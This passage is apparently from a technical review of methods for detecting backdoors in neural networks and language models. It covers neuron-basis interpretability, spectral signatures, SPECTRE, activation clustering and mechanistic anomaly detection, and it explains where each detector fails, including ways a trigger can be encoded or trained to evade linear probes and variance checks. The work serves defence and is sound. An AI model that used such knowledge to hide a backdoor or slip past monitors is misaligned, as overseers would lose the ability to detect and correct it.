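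Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this kind of comparison neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Their fine-tuned models included some with planted backdoors, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method assumes that the two models share coordinates, which is reasonable after fine-tuning but not for models trained separately from scratch. Fine-tuning also makes many legitimate changes, so a difference needs further investigation to tell whether it is a problem.

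If no clean version exists, a copy of the network with random weights could serve as a crude reference. Sparse autoencoders find interpretable-looking directions even in such networks, presumably because the text itself contains rare and distinctive words. A direction that is equally non-Gaussian in the random copy probably reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. But this comparison wouldn't filter out directions that normal training adds, so most of the directions for topics and phrases would probably stay on the list.

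Defenders can also read the top examples for each direction, as Liu and Han's annotators did. This is slow and works only if the pool contains triggered inputs. GPT-2 Small would have 9,216 directions to read if every layer yielded a full set, and the two signs of each can mean different things. Labels can also be misleading. Liu and Han found a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma publicly labeled as being about positive affirmations and encouragement. It scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasms, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 41 on one about a man who likes cars and football. They concluded that it tracks gender more than encouragement.

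Even an accurate label describes only what activates a direction, while a backdoor also depends on what the direction makes the model do. A causal test can check this by changing the activations and watching the output:

1. Take inputs that score unusually high along the direction.
2. Set that score to a typical value, using the writing map to change the activation, and let the model continue from there.
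3. Check whether some odd behaviour disappears.
4. Add the same amount of the direction to normal inputs and check whether the behaviour appears.

If pushing a polite model's activations along the "pls" direction made it abusive, that would be far stronger evidence of a backdoor than any kurtosis score. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger for this test, but has to recognise the bad behaviour. A large push in any direction can disrupt a model's output, so the defender also has to try equally large pushes along ordinary directions for comparison.

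Liu and Han ran a related test with news topics. They removed the directions most tied to one topic and measured the effect on classifiers trained to recognise each topic from the activations. When they removed a few directions, ICA lowered the score for the intended topic more selectively than public sparse autoencoders did. When they removed many, the sparse autoencoders matched ICA and sometimes did better. Because the classifiers used activations rather than the model's text, the test shows that the directions carry information about topics but does not show whether they affect what the model writes.

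### Single neurons as candidate directions

A defender could skip the search if a model's neurons already gave the right directions. These neurons are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each transformer layer. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so each has its own writing direction.

Checking a fixed list of neurons also greatly reduces the risk of mistaking noise for structure. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. If their values were pure Gaussian noise, the highest excess kurtosis among them in a pool of 10,000 activations would be about 0.2 or 0.3, compared with about 58 for a search over every direction.

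Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace computations through a model. Their paper is one of several publications in 2026 that challenged a view most interpretability researchers had held for years, that neurons mix unrelated concepts and are therefore poor units to study.

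In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

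Cammarata argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs developed from one original job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on choices such as the threshold below which the analyst ignores activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of John's Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

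They read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A defender could use it to look for neurons whose inputs have no sensible connection to their outputs, such as one that responds to a year and promotes insults. This check would raise some false alarms, because a sensible connection can be easy to miss, as the John neuron shows.

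Other evidence is less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components of the activations gave better explanations than neurons did. Cammarata blames much of the mess in early image models on their architecture, which might explain this result. The disagreement may also be partly about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for a unit with a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and that a neuron can meet one criterion and fail another.

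A backdoor could also involve many neurons, each contributing a little. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports that one model's loss rose by just 2.9 percent when only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons were kept in the active parts of each layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of the neurons they had. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number grew about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

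*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the most serious objection for backdoors. It argues that the distribution of prompts matters because interpretability is supposed to reveal behaviour that nobody expected. A neuron can look clean on every text the researchers tried and still respond to a trigger that none of those texts contained.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and so 3.3 million poles. Even if Cammarata's estimate is right and 2 to 4 percent of these are unexplained, a defender would still have 65,000 to 130,000 poles to check, and a neuron that carries a trigger could just as easily be among the explained ones.

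### A feature that depends on distance

Some features don't correspond to high or low values along a direction. For a puzzle about such a feature, the AI safety training organisation BlueDot trained a small network to detect eight properties of a short text, such as whether it asks a question or mentions food. A linear classifier could read seven of them from a 64-dimensional hidden layer with an AUROC of at least 0.995. On the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, its AUROC was 0.487, no better than guessing. A small nonlinear classifier read this property from the same activations with an AUROC of 0.987.

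A published solution works through the simplest explanations first. The country feature wasn't a logical combination of two others, and texts with and without countries had no separate centres. Activation length gave an AUROC of 0.79, so it explained only part of the pattern. The solver then fitted a quadratic score to the eight leading principal components:

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b

This raised the AUROC to 0.973. The eigenvectors of A show the directions in which distance matters. One eigenvalue had more than three times the magnitude of any other, and its eigenvector had a cosine of 0.87 with the food direction.

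The network was storing both features along the food direction. Texts about food fell on one side of zero and the rest fell on the opposite side, while texts that mentioned a country stayed close to zero on either side. The squared projection onto the food direction detected countries with an AUROC of 0.976. The texts had nearly equal numbers of every combination of food and country, so the network wasn't relying on a correlation between them.

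Subtracting the average activation for texts without a country from the average for texts with one would fail here even with perfect labels, because the two averages almost coincide. Projection pursuit could do better by searching for low kurtosis. Points along the food direction form four groups, and if these were sharp and equally large, the excess kurtosis would be between −2 and −1. But an annotator who read only the texts at the two extremes would label the direction "food" and miss the countries in the middle. When a pattern was unclear, Liu and Han's annotators also read examples with middling and near-zero scores, and a defender should do this routinely.

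A rare trigger with the same encoding would be much harder to find, because a small group that collapses to the centre barely changes the kurtosis. An attacker might also train a model to hide a trigger this way. The puzzle's solver trained a new network to make its country feature unreadable to any linear classifier on two dedicated dimensions. The linear AUROC fell to 0.519, while a nonlinear classifier still reached 0.974.

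Features can also occupy more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that language models arrange in circles, and showed that moving an activation around the circle changes the output predictably. Points spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions have an excess kurtosis of

−6 / (k + 2)

in every direction. For a circle, k is 2 and the score is −1.5, so a search would find the plane of the circle, but no direction within it would stand out. In 64 dimensions the score is only −0.09. If normal activations lay on such a sphere and triggered ones at its centre, distance from the centre would separate them perfectly, even though every projection looked almost Gaussian.

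## Poisoned training sets: spectral signatures, clustering and backdoor neurons

A defender who has the poisoned training set can delete the most suspicious examples and retrain the model without working out what every unusual direction means. Deleting some clean examples by mistake usually does little harm. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, group three methods that find suspicious examples by looking for anomalies in their activations: spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering. The first two look for directions with too much variance, and the third looks for two separate groups.

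### Spectral signatures

When an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of planes and labels them as birds, the class "bird" contains two groups. The trigger is strong evidence for the label, so training encourages the network to represent it strongly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the trace this leaves:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any triggered examples.
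2. For each class, record every example's activation at a late layer and subtract the class average.
3. Stack these centred activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, which is the leading principal component of the class.
4. Give each example x the score ((x − μ)·v)², where μ is the class average.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of triggered examples.
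6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let p be the triggered share of the class, D the distance between the centres of the two groups, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

D² ≥ 6σ²/p

If this condition holds, some threshold along v separates the groups almost completely. Less than a fraction p of the clean examples score above it, and less than a fraction p of the triggered examples score below it. For small p, the triggered group adds about pD² to the variance along the separating direction, so the condition requires this extra variance to be at least 6σ².

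They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes, and the attacker added 250 or 500 triggered images to one class. The method missed at most seven of the 500 and up to 57 of the 250. It missed the most when the network had learned the backdoor poorly. The backdoor with 57 misses worked on only 74 percent of test images, while in the main results the method missed no triggered images for backdoors that worked on at least 98 percent. After retraining, the attacks succeeded about as often as a clean network makes the same mistake by chance.

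The theorem alone doesn't explain this success. In the bird experiment, adding triggered planes moved the class average by 6.19. If there were 500 planes among 5,500 images, the distance D between the centres of the planes and the birds was 11 times as large, or about 68. The planes then added about 380 to the variance along the separating direction, compared with 285 for the largest ordinary direction. That was enough to make the trigger stand out, but D² was only about a quarter of what the theorem requires. The condition is stricter than necessary because it has to cover every distribution with the given variances.

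Simpler measurements did not work as well. The lengths of clean and triggered activations overlapped substantially, projections onto a random vector didn't separate the two groups, and the method failed on raw pixels. The method still worked on activations when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets", although this should have increased the ordinary variance.

### When variance hides the trigger

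Spectral signatures can easily miss the backdoor in the earlier 768-dimensional example, where 1 percent of inputs are triggered and lie 10 standard deviations from the rest. The variance along the separating direction is only 1.99. If even one direction unrelated to the backdoor has variance 100, it becomes the top singular vector, and the method removes the inputs that are most extreme along it, whether or not they are triggered.

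Keeping two singular vectors would include the trigger direction. But if the defender just adds the two squared projections, the ordinary direction dominates the total, and the AUROC is only about 0.8. If 50 ordinary directions had variance above 1.99, the defender would have to keep 51 vectors to include the trigger direction.

Whitening with the covariance of the whole pool gives every direction a variance of one. Neither the ordinary direction nor the trigger direction then has higher variance than the rest, so the top singular vector is arbitrary. Whitening doesn't change the excess kurtosis of 23.5 along the trigger direction, because rescaling a projection doesn't change its shape. Projection pursuit can therefore still find the trigger, given enough data.

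Variance needs fewer inputs than kurtosis if no ordinary direction has unusually high variance. If the normal activations have variance one in every direction and the pool contains 10,000 inputs, standard theory predicts that the leading principal component will have a cosine of about 0.92 with the trigger direction, which is enough to separate the triggered inputs almost perfectly. A search for maximum kurtosis would fail on the same pool, because individual activations create false directions that score about 58. The finite-sample guarantee that Tran and colleagues give requires a number of inputs roughly proportional to the number of dimensions, while unclipped kurtosis needs a number proportional to the square of the number of dimensions.

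A defender should therefore check the variance before whitening and search for non-Gaussian directions afterwards. The two searches also benefit differently from class labels. If an attacker adds 500 triggered examples to one class of a 50,000-example dataset, they make up 1 percent of the whole pool but 9.1 percent of that class. Assuming the same shift of 10 standard deviations, searching the class alone has these effects:

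| | Whole pool | One class |
|---|---|---|
| Variance added by the trigger | 0.98 | 8.3 |
| Excess kurtosis along the trigger direction | 23.5 | 4.9 |
| False maximum from single activations | 12 | 107 |

Searching one class at a time makes the trigger much easier to find by variance and much harder to find by kurtosis. Differences between the ten classes also add many ordinary directions to the whole pool, a disadvantage not shown in the table. Language models that produce free text have no classes to search separately, so a defender may have to search the whole pool.

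### SPECTRE: whitening without the triggered examples

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the separating direction often has low variance in real activations, which made spectral signatures fail under most of the attacks they tried. They instead whiten with the covariance of the clean examples alone, so that ordinary directions have variance one and the trigger direction has more. A defender with a trusted set could estimate this covariance from that set, but SPECTRE estimates it from the poisoned class, using a robust estimator designed to tolerate a small share of corrupted data.

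In theory, robust estimation needs about d²/p² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 images per class in 4,096 dimensions, so they first reduced the data to its top k principal components. This discards the trigger if k is too small, and if k is too large, the covariance of badly behaved directions has to be estimated from too little data. No fixed k worked in every experiment, so SPECTRE tries many values, removes the suspects each time, and keeps the k that gives the highest average outlier score, with the covariance computed from the remaining examples. The same procedure identifies the class that the attacker targeted, and it was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33 percent.

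The outlier score, called a quantum-entropy score, is a compromise between two obvious choices. Squared length gives equal weight to every direction, while squared projection onto the top principal component ignores all but one. For a whitened activation h, SPECTRE computes

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Here S is the covariance of the whitened pool, ‖S‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. Setting α to zero gives the squared length divided by the number of dimensions, and a very large α gives the squared projection. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4.

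In the 768-dimensional example, S is 1.99 along the trigger direction and 1 along every other direction. Q therefore gives the trigger direction a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and the others a weight of 1. Before division by Tr(Q), the trigger direction contributes about 5,500 to the score of a triggered input and 55 to that of a normal one. The other 767 directions together contribute about 767 to each score, so the score separates the groups far better than squared length alone.

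The quantum-entropy compromise also helped in practice. In an attack with 500 triggered images, squared length missed three, the top component missed 118, and the quantum-entropy score missed none. In a weaker attack with 62 triggered images, squared length missed 22, while the top component and the quantum-entropy score each missed five.

Hayase and colleagues then tested how much the whitening mattered. The table shows how many triggered images the method removed from CIFAR-10 with different kinds of whitening, for two attacks, one that changed a single pixel and one that added a faint wave pattern.

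| Attack | Triggered images | No whitening | Covariance of the whole pool | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Wave | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Wave | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Wave | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

The pool-covariance column is the most relevant to projection pursuit, which usually whitens the data this way. All directions then have the same variance, so the quantum-entropy score depends on little besides an activation's length. It still found many of the triggered images, presumably because a small cluster remains far from the centre after whitening. A search for non-Gaussian directions might have found more, but the experiment didn't include one.

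Removing most of the triggered images doesn't always disable the backdoor. In the pixel attack with 125 triggered images, ordinary spectral signatures raised the backdoor's success rate on test images from 63 percent with no defence to 83 percent, because the method deleted clean images. SPECTRE reduced the rate to zero.

### Spectral signatures on code models

For language models that work with code, researchers had usually kept the top 10 singular vectors and removed 1.5 times the known number of poisoned examples. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these settings worked well in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They poisoned 1, 5 or 10 percent of a dataset of Python functions paired with short descriptions, so that a model would describe any function containing a trigger as one that loads safely from disk. The triggers were a fixed piece of code,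 code varied according to a grammar, or changes adapted to each function. Without a defence, all the attacks had a 100 percent success rate, even when only 1 percent of the data was poisoned.

Le and colleagues compared 28 configurations of the defence on each of the nine attacks. They varied the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, took activations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removed either 10 or 15 percent of the data. Removing a fixed share is more realistic than removing a multiple of the poisoning rate, because a defender wouldn't know that rate. The researchers count the usual configuration as suboptimal for six of the nine attacks, although a different one lowered the attack's success rate in only five. Some of the improvements were large, such as the one for the grammar-based trigger at a 5 percent poisoning rate, where the success rate after retraining was 100 percent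 with the usual configuration and 4 percent with the best one.

The best number of singular vectors depended on the poisoning rate. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks after the defence, so lower is better.

| Poisoned share | Fewer than 10 vectors | 10 or more vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The 1 percent result fits the 768-dimensional example. A rare trigger adds little variance, so its direction ranks low among the principal components, and a defender needs many components to capture it. At 10 percent, the variance along the trigger direction would be 10 instead of 1.99, and the direction would rank higher. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer vectors work better at higher rates, but the evidence is weak because the differences at 5 and 10 percent are smaller than the margins of error.

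They also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples a method removes, is a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. This makes sense because the attacks needed few poisoned examples. If a method removes 90 percent of the poisoned examples from a dataset that was 10 percent poisoned, about 1 percent of the remaining data is still poisoned, which was enough for every attack to succeed.

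A smaller experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent language model, with 1 percent of the data poisoned. Increasing the number of vectors from 10 to 50 reduced the success rate of the grammar-based attack from 100 to 50 percent and that of the adaptive attack from 25 to 12.5 percent. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These round figures suggest that the test contained very few triggered examples. The researchers also knew the poisoning rate when they chose the configuration.

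### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for backdoors in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. For each class, they took the last hidden layer's activations for all examples, reduced them to 10 independent components with ICA, and split them into two clusters with k-means. K-means assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

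When 10 percent of each class in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was poisoned, clustering the activations correctly classified 99.97 percent of examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs when at least 15 percent of the class was poisoned, or on film reviews when 10 percent of the negative class was poisoned. It also worked on a class that combined sevens, eights and nines. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network never learns to distinguish subgroups within a class, whereas poisoned examples still resemble the class they came from.

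This is weak evidence for projection pursuit. The paper reports that ICA was "more effective" than principal components, but it gives no figures for that comparison, and its plots show clear clusters in the first three principal components.

ICA's search for non-Gaussian directions may have had no effect on the clusters Chen and colleagues found. To find 10 components, standard FastICA keeps the 10 leading principal components, whitens them, and then rotates the result to make each axis as non-Gaussian as possible. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, and k-means uses only distances. If they ran ICA this way, any advantage over principal components must have come from the whitening.

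The clustering step would also work less well with rarer triggers. Two-cluster k-means aims to minimise the variance within clusters. In whitened data, cutting a Gaussian direction in half removes 2/π of its variance, or 64 percent. Separating the triggered inputs in the 768-dimensional example removes only 0.99/1.99, or 50 percent, of the variance along their direction. The best split would therefore cut the normal inputs in half and leave the triggered ones mixed in with them. For a shift of 10 standard deviations, separating the triggered inputs is the better split only if they make up more than about 1.8 percent of the data. Projection pursuit avoids this problem because kurtosis is high for a small distant cluster and near zero for a Gaussian direction.

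Because k-means always returns two clusters, the defender also needs a way to tell whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while a poisoned class usually split according to its poisoned share.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap.
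- **Retraining without the cluster.** If a new model assigns the removed examples to some other class, they were probably poisoned. This was the most reliable test but also the slowest.

Clustering did less well in later tests. Hayase and colleagues tried k-means without ICA on the single-pixel attack with 500 triggered images. Even though they specified which cluster to remove images from, the backdoor worked 82 percent of the time after retraining. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates features poorly for subtle triggers such as a single pixel.

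Clustering did no better on backdoors that nobody had planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) computed silhouette scores for sets of images with and without patterns that act as triggers in ordinary models. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets had more suspicious scores than the sets with triggers.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version of the idea to a network that detects cyberattacks. Instead of activations, it clusters how much each input feature contributed to each prediction, then compares each cluster's average with that of the largest cluster. A trigger should make the same feature contribute strongly throughout a cluster, which gives the defender a clue to what the trigger is. In the experiments, the method worked with 1 percent of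 samples poisoned. But the network had only about 10,500 weights and 121 named input features, and a human expert still had to judge whether a suspicious pattern was planted or incidental.

### Gram matrices and higher powers

Spectral signatures rely on triggered and clean examples having different average activations. This assumption becomes weaker when every input has its own trigger. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, dealt with such attacks by looking at how features occur together. For one image, a convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at every position. If v is the matrix with one row per feature map, the Gram matrix is

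G = vvᵀ

Each entry is the sum of the position-by-position products of two feature maps. Beatrix also raises the values in v to higher powers before multiplying, which emphasises the strongest activations, then takes the corresponding root of the result. Powers up to four were enough.

For each entry, Beatrix learns a normal range from about 30 clean images per class. The range uses the median and the typical distance from the median, which a few odd images barely affect. An image's score depends on how far its entries fall outside their ranges. On triggers that differed between inputs, Beatrix achieved an F1 score of 91.1 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for the best earlier method. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged inputs that are truly triggered. Beatrix still identified the targeted class when it had only eight clean images per class, or when up to 16 percent of the supposedly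 clean images were poisoned.

Beatrix uses higher powers, as kurtosis does, but its Gram matrices describe how features combine within one input, whereas kurtosis describes how a set of inputs is distributed along one direction. The two could be used together. Products of pairs of features would help with the country feature in BlueDot's puzzle, where texts that mention a country lie near zero along the food direction. The squared projection onto that direction is a weighted sum of such products, so an anomaly that depends on distance from zero becomes an ordinary direction in the space of products. But a layer with 512 features has 131,328 distinct products, and a search over all of them would need an enormous pool of inputs.

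Ma and colleagues also ran a standard test of normality on individual features and found that about 60 percent failed. They used this to argue against defences that model activations as Gaussian. It is a problem for projection pursuit too, because it means being non-Gaussian doesn't make a feature suspicious.

### Backdoor neurons with two peaks

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues reported that some neurons in backdoored image classifiers have two-peaked distributions, with clean images forming one peak and triggered images the other. They looked at each neuron's value before the network applies its nonlinear function, because that function can cut off part of the distribution. Most neurons had a single, roughly Gaussian peak that hardly changed when the trigger was added to the images.

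Their defence rescales each neuron's values to variance one and estimates the entropy of their distribution. Low entropy means that the distribution is far from Gaussian. The defence then removes any neuron whose entropy is more than three standard deviations below its layer's average on CIFAR-10, or four on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The method does not require retraining.

This is negentropy used as a projection index, but applied to a fixed list of neurons instead of a search over all directions. Zheng and colleagues tested it against seven attacks on each dataset, with 10 percent of the training images poisoned:

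| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94–100% | 0.6–8.9% | 0.9 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57–100% | 0.02–17.1% | 2.3 points |

An attack that uses reflections as triggers had the highest remaining success rate on both datasets. Zheng and colleagues think its two peaks may be closer together.

These results are the best evidence that a measure of non-Gaussian shape can locate a backdoor without labels on individual examples. Removing the neurons with unusual distributions stopped the backdoor from working, which is stronger evidence than the distributions alone. But the results depend on the trigger having a large effect on single neurons. If a shift of 10 standard deviations were spread evenly over 768 neurons, each would move by 0.36 standard deviations and none would have a second peak in its distribution,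 though a search over directions could still find the trigger.

The poisoning rate also matters, and it affects entropy differently from kurtosis. The table shows the three signals for two clusters 10 standard deviations apart. The last column is how far the entropy falls below a Gaussian's, in nats.

| Triggered share | Variance | Excess kurtosis | Entropy shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4.1 | 0.83 |
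| 1% | 1.99 | 23.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 1.10 | 8.2 | 0.04 |

Variance and entropy both give their strongest signal at 10 percent, the rate Zheng and colleagues used, while kurtosis gives its strongest at 1 percent. Good results for entropy at 10 percent therefore don't show how well it would detect rare triggers, or how well a kurtosis search would do at either rate.

### How close this comes to testing projection pursuit

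Each of these experiments includes part of a projection pursuit search for backdoors. Chen and colleagues ran ICA on activations from poisoned data, but their clustering method probably ignored the directions ICA found. Zheng and colleagues measured how non-Gaussian activations were, but only for individual neurons in image classifiers. Le and colleagues looked for high-variance directions in language models. Liu and Han ran a full search for non-Gaussian directions in language models, but they were looking for interpretable features rather than backdoors.

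Researchers could test this directly on models with known backdoors, such as those in *ToxScreen*, by running the poisoned training data back through them. They would whiten the activations, search with several indices, and check whether any direction they find separates the triggered inputs. They would also need to report how many ordinary directions rank above that one. At the 10 percent poisoning rate of most *ToxScreen* models, a trigger with a shift of 10 standard deviations would have an excess kurtosis of only 4.1, well below that of many ordinary word directions in GPT-2. Kurtosis would be more likely to reveal the trigger at lower poisoning rates.

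Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would be the natural baselines for projection pursuit, and every method should remove the same number of examples. The fairest comparison would be how often the backdoor still works after retraining, since a method can remove most of the triggered examples and leave enough to implant the backdoor. The test should also include stronger attacks that reduce the separation between triggered and normal activations.

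## Mechanistic anomaly detection

A defender who monitors a model in use has no poisoned training set to clean. They may have a trusted set, though, and can check whether the model handles each new input the way it handles trusted ones. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs can't be trusted.)

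### The usual reason for an output

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In all the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model might output the same picture because it predicts that a thief will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The defender wants an alarm in this case because the output has a new cause, even though it looks normal.

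Let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the output on input x, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over the trusted inputs, f varies around its average E[f]. Suppose the defender has an explanation of that variation in terms of the model's weights. For a new input x*, they work out how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

the explanation accounts for, and flag the output if too much is left over.

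A trusted set might contain a few bad cases, so ARC proposes a cautious rule. Suppose an output can arise for N separate reasons, and the bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those cases could then be the full list of good reasons. The defender flags a new output if at least one such set fails to explain it. This rule can be too cautious. If a billion equally common reasons produce the behaviour and ε is one in a billion, it flags every output.

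New good behaviour causes a more serious kind of false alarm. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted data, a model that foils its first robbery keeps the diamond safe for an unusual reason, and the detector may treat this like tampering with the cameras. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, but hadn't worked out the details. After a successful defence, both sensors read normally for the same reason, that the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately.

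Ordinary outlier detection instead looks for strange inputs, but a model can process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. Outlier detection is much easier to carry out, because mechanistic anomaly detection requires an explanation, and ARC had neither an adequate definition of one nor a way to find one in a large network. Most detectors researchers have tested replace the explanation with a statistical summary of the trusted activations and flag whatever departs from it.

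ARC recommended backdoors as an early test because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms and the experimenter knows which one produced each output. It expected that recognising a triggered input when it arrives would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

### Detectors that use a trusted set

The most common detector is the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

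where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations. This is the length of the activation after whitening with the trusted set. It is also the result of a search over projections. Along any direction, the defender can count how many trusted standard deviations separate x from the trusted mean. The largest count over all directions is M(x), and the direction that gives it is Σ⁻¹(x − μ). Mahalanobis distance therefore already searches every direction, but for one activation at a time.

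In many dimensions, every activation is extreme in some direction, and such a search finds that direction. In the running 768-dimensional example, a typical normal activation has a distance of 27.7 and a typical triggered one 29.5. A threshold at 29.5 catches about half the triggered inputs and flags 0.7 percent of normal ones. If the defender knew the trigger direction, a threshold along it, halfway between the two groups, would misclassify fewer than one input in a million.

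Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance of the trusted set, so it ignores clusters, gaps and other features of the distribution's shape. In BlueDot's puzzle, texts that mentioned a country lay near zero along the food direction, between the texts about food and the rest. If the trusted set had contained no countries, Mahalanobis distance would have rated the country texts as the most normal along that direction.

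The local outlier factor can detect such a gap because it keeps every trusted activation instead of a summary. It finds the new activation's nearest trusted neighbours and compares the density of points around the activation with the density around those neighbours. An activation in an empty region between two dense clusters scores highly even if it is close to the overall mean. However, in hundreds of dimensions most points are about the same distance apart, which makes differences in density hard to measure.

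*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) calls detectors like these "online" because they can judge an input as soon as it arrives. "Offline" detectors also use a pool of unlabelled new inputs, so the defender has to wait until there are enough of them.

One offline detector, the likelihood ratio, fits one Gaussian to the trusted set and another to the pool, then compares how probable the activation is under each. With perfect estimates, this would work very well on the running example, because the two Gaussians differ only along the trigger direction and the noise in the other 767 dimensions cancels. A triggered input would be about e²⁵ times as probable under the pool's Gaussian, while a typical normal input would be slightly more probable under the trusted one. In practice, both covariance matrices contain estimation errors,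 which don't cancel. A Gaussian mixture detector starts from the same two Gaussians, then repeatedly reassigns the new inputs between them and refits both.

All these detectors usually work on activations, which can be unusual without affecting the model's answer. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution features, which estimate effects on the answer. For a yes-or-no question, let g be the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Replacing the output a of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with its average ā would change g by roughly

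(ā − a) · ∂g/∂a

With the gradient, the defender doesn't have to rerun the model for every head. The defender lists the estimates for all the heads in a layer, then computes the list's Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor. This is closer to what Christiano had in mind, because two inputs with the same answer can get different scores if different heads produced that answer.

### Whitening with the trusted set

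The offline detector that did best in these experiments is the quantum-entropy score, which SPECTRE used on poisoned training sets. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, introduced it for data that may contain several kinds of outlier at once. Looking only at the direction of greatest variance would catch one kind and could miss others. Dong and colleagues instead choose a weighting U of directions that maximises

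α · ⟨U, S⟩ + H(U)

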